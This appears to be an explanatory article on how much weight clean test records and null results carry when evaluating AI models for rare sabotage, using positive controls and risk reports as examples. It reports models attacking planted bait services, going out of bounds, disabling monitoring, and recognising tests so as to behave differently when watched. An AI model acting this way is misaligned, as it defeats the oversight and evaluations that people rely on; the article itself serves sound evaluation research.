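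The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Kaur points out that nearly all the failures in use could come from a kind of task that tests almost never include, and no number of clean runs on other tasks would reveal this.

OpenAI planted two vulnerable services as bait in very difficult hacking challenges. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that observing no failures does not establish that Astra would respect every restriction in other settings. In the AI Security Institute's own difficult hacking challenges, Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs.

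A model that recognizes tests can make the bound almost meaningless. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and never sabotages those. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of a clean record over 300 runs, compared with 5% if it never recognized a test. Only about 30 of the 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound should be about 10%.

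Evaluators rarely know what share of tests a model recognizes. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

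More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding work and had Astra produce the next turn of each. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the responses (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, such as disabling monitoring systems. It flagged none as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the formula, zero in 54,218 puts the upper limit on the rate of such plans at about 55 per million tasks. But the monitor may miss some, and if it would catch only half, the limit doubles. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 0.76% for the original work, which came from a mix of models.

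### When a null result is evidence

A *null result*, in which testers look for a danger and find none, is informative only if they would probably have found the danger in a model that had it. Kaur expresses this with two rates. If a procedure gives a positive result for a share *q*₁ of dangerous models and *q*₀ of harmless ones, each independent null result multiplies the odds of danger by

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

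With rates of 90% and 10%, as in the earlier example of five evaluations, one null result divides the odds by nine. With rates of 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5, even though the procedure catches the same share of dangerous models. If the rates are equal, a null result leaves the odds unchanged.

Measuring *q*₁ requires a *positive control*, a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

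Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous sabotage ability and is hiding it. The developer trains ten other models to have this ability and hide it, and its testers expose eight of them. The testers also wrongly report the ability in one of ten models that lack it. Three teams then test the new model independently and find nothing. Each null result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2/0.9, so the three together lower the probability from 20% to 0.3%. In the earlier example of losses, safeguards were worthwhile above about 1%, so the developer could now do without them. After only two null results, the probability would have been 1.2%, still slightly above that threshold.

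This conclusion depends heavily on the 80% detection rate:

| Share of such models that a team would expose | Probability of danger after three null results |
|---|---|
| 80%, as measured | 0.3% |
| 44%, the low end of the 95% interval for 8 of 10 | 5.6% |
| 30%, because the new model hides its ability better than the controls | 11% |
| 10%, the same as the false alarm rate | 20% |

Kaur warns especially about the third case. If the new model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, the controls make the procedure look better than it is. The teams may also share a blind spot. If one dangerous model in ten would fool every team, and the overall detection rate is still 80%, three null results leave a 3.4% probability that the model is dangerous.

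The teams can't solve this by counting each prompt as a separate trial. When a tester chooses each prompt based on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

Sol served as a kind of positive control in OpenAI's bait test. It took the bait more than half the time, which shows that the test can clearly expose the tendency in a model that has it. Astra's rate of zero is therefore good evidence that it behaves better than Sol in that setting, but weaker evidence about its behavior in other settings.

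Kaur accepts that clean records can be strong evidence about common behavior. A clean record on 520 prompts divides the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 14, but it divides the odds of 0.01% rather than 0.005% by only 1.03. When the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve its odds against a rate half as large. A developer worried about rare, catastrophic sabotage therefore needs other evidence, such as forecasts of rare outputs or proof that the model lacks a necessary skill.

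### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic combines evidence about ability and tendency in a written argument. In its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models deployed that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". In the full report, Anthropic (2025) claims separately that the models were weak at deception on complex tasks and that they lacked consistent dangerous goals. It also says that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the sabotage abilities.

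If either claim is true, the risk is low. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that both claims are wrong is 1%. But the errors are probably not independent, since a model that is good at deception could also hide its goals from an audit. If discovering that the model is good at deception would reduce Anthropic's confidence in the second claim to 50%, the chance that both are wrong is 5%. The report considers, for each claim, whether deception could have distorted the evidence.

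METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some mild misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed. Because of these misses, the assessment's null results deserve less weight, although it might still catch severe behavior.

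Outside reviewers can find such gaps, but Anthropic does not always have them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which now cover sabotage. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August edition.

METR also wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is also a null result, but it covers far more tasks than any test, and the tasks are real. Its value depends on whether anyone would have noticed successful sabotage within a few weeks, and a flaw hidden in code or research could easily take longer to find.
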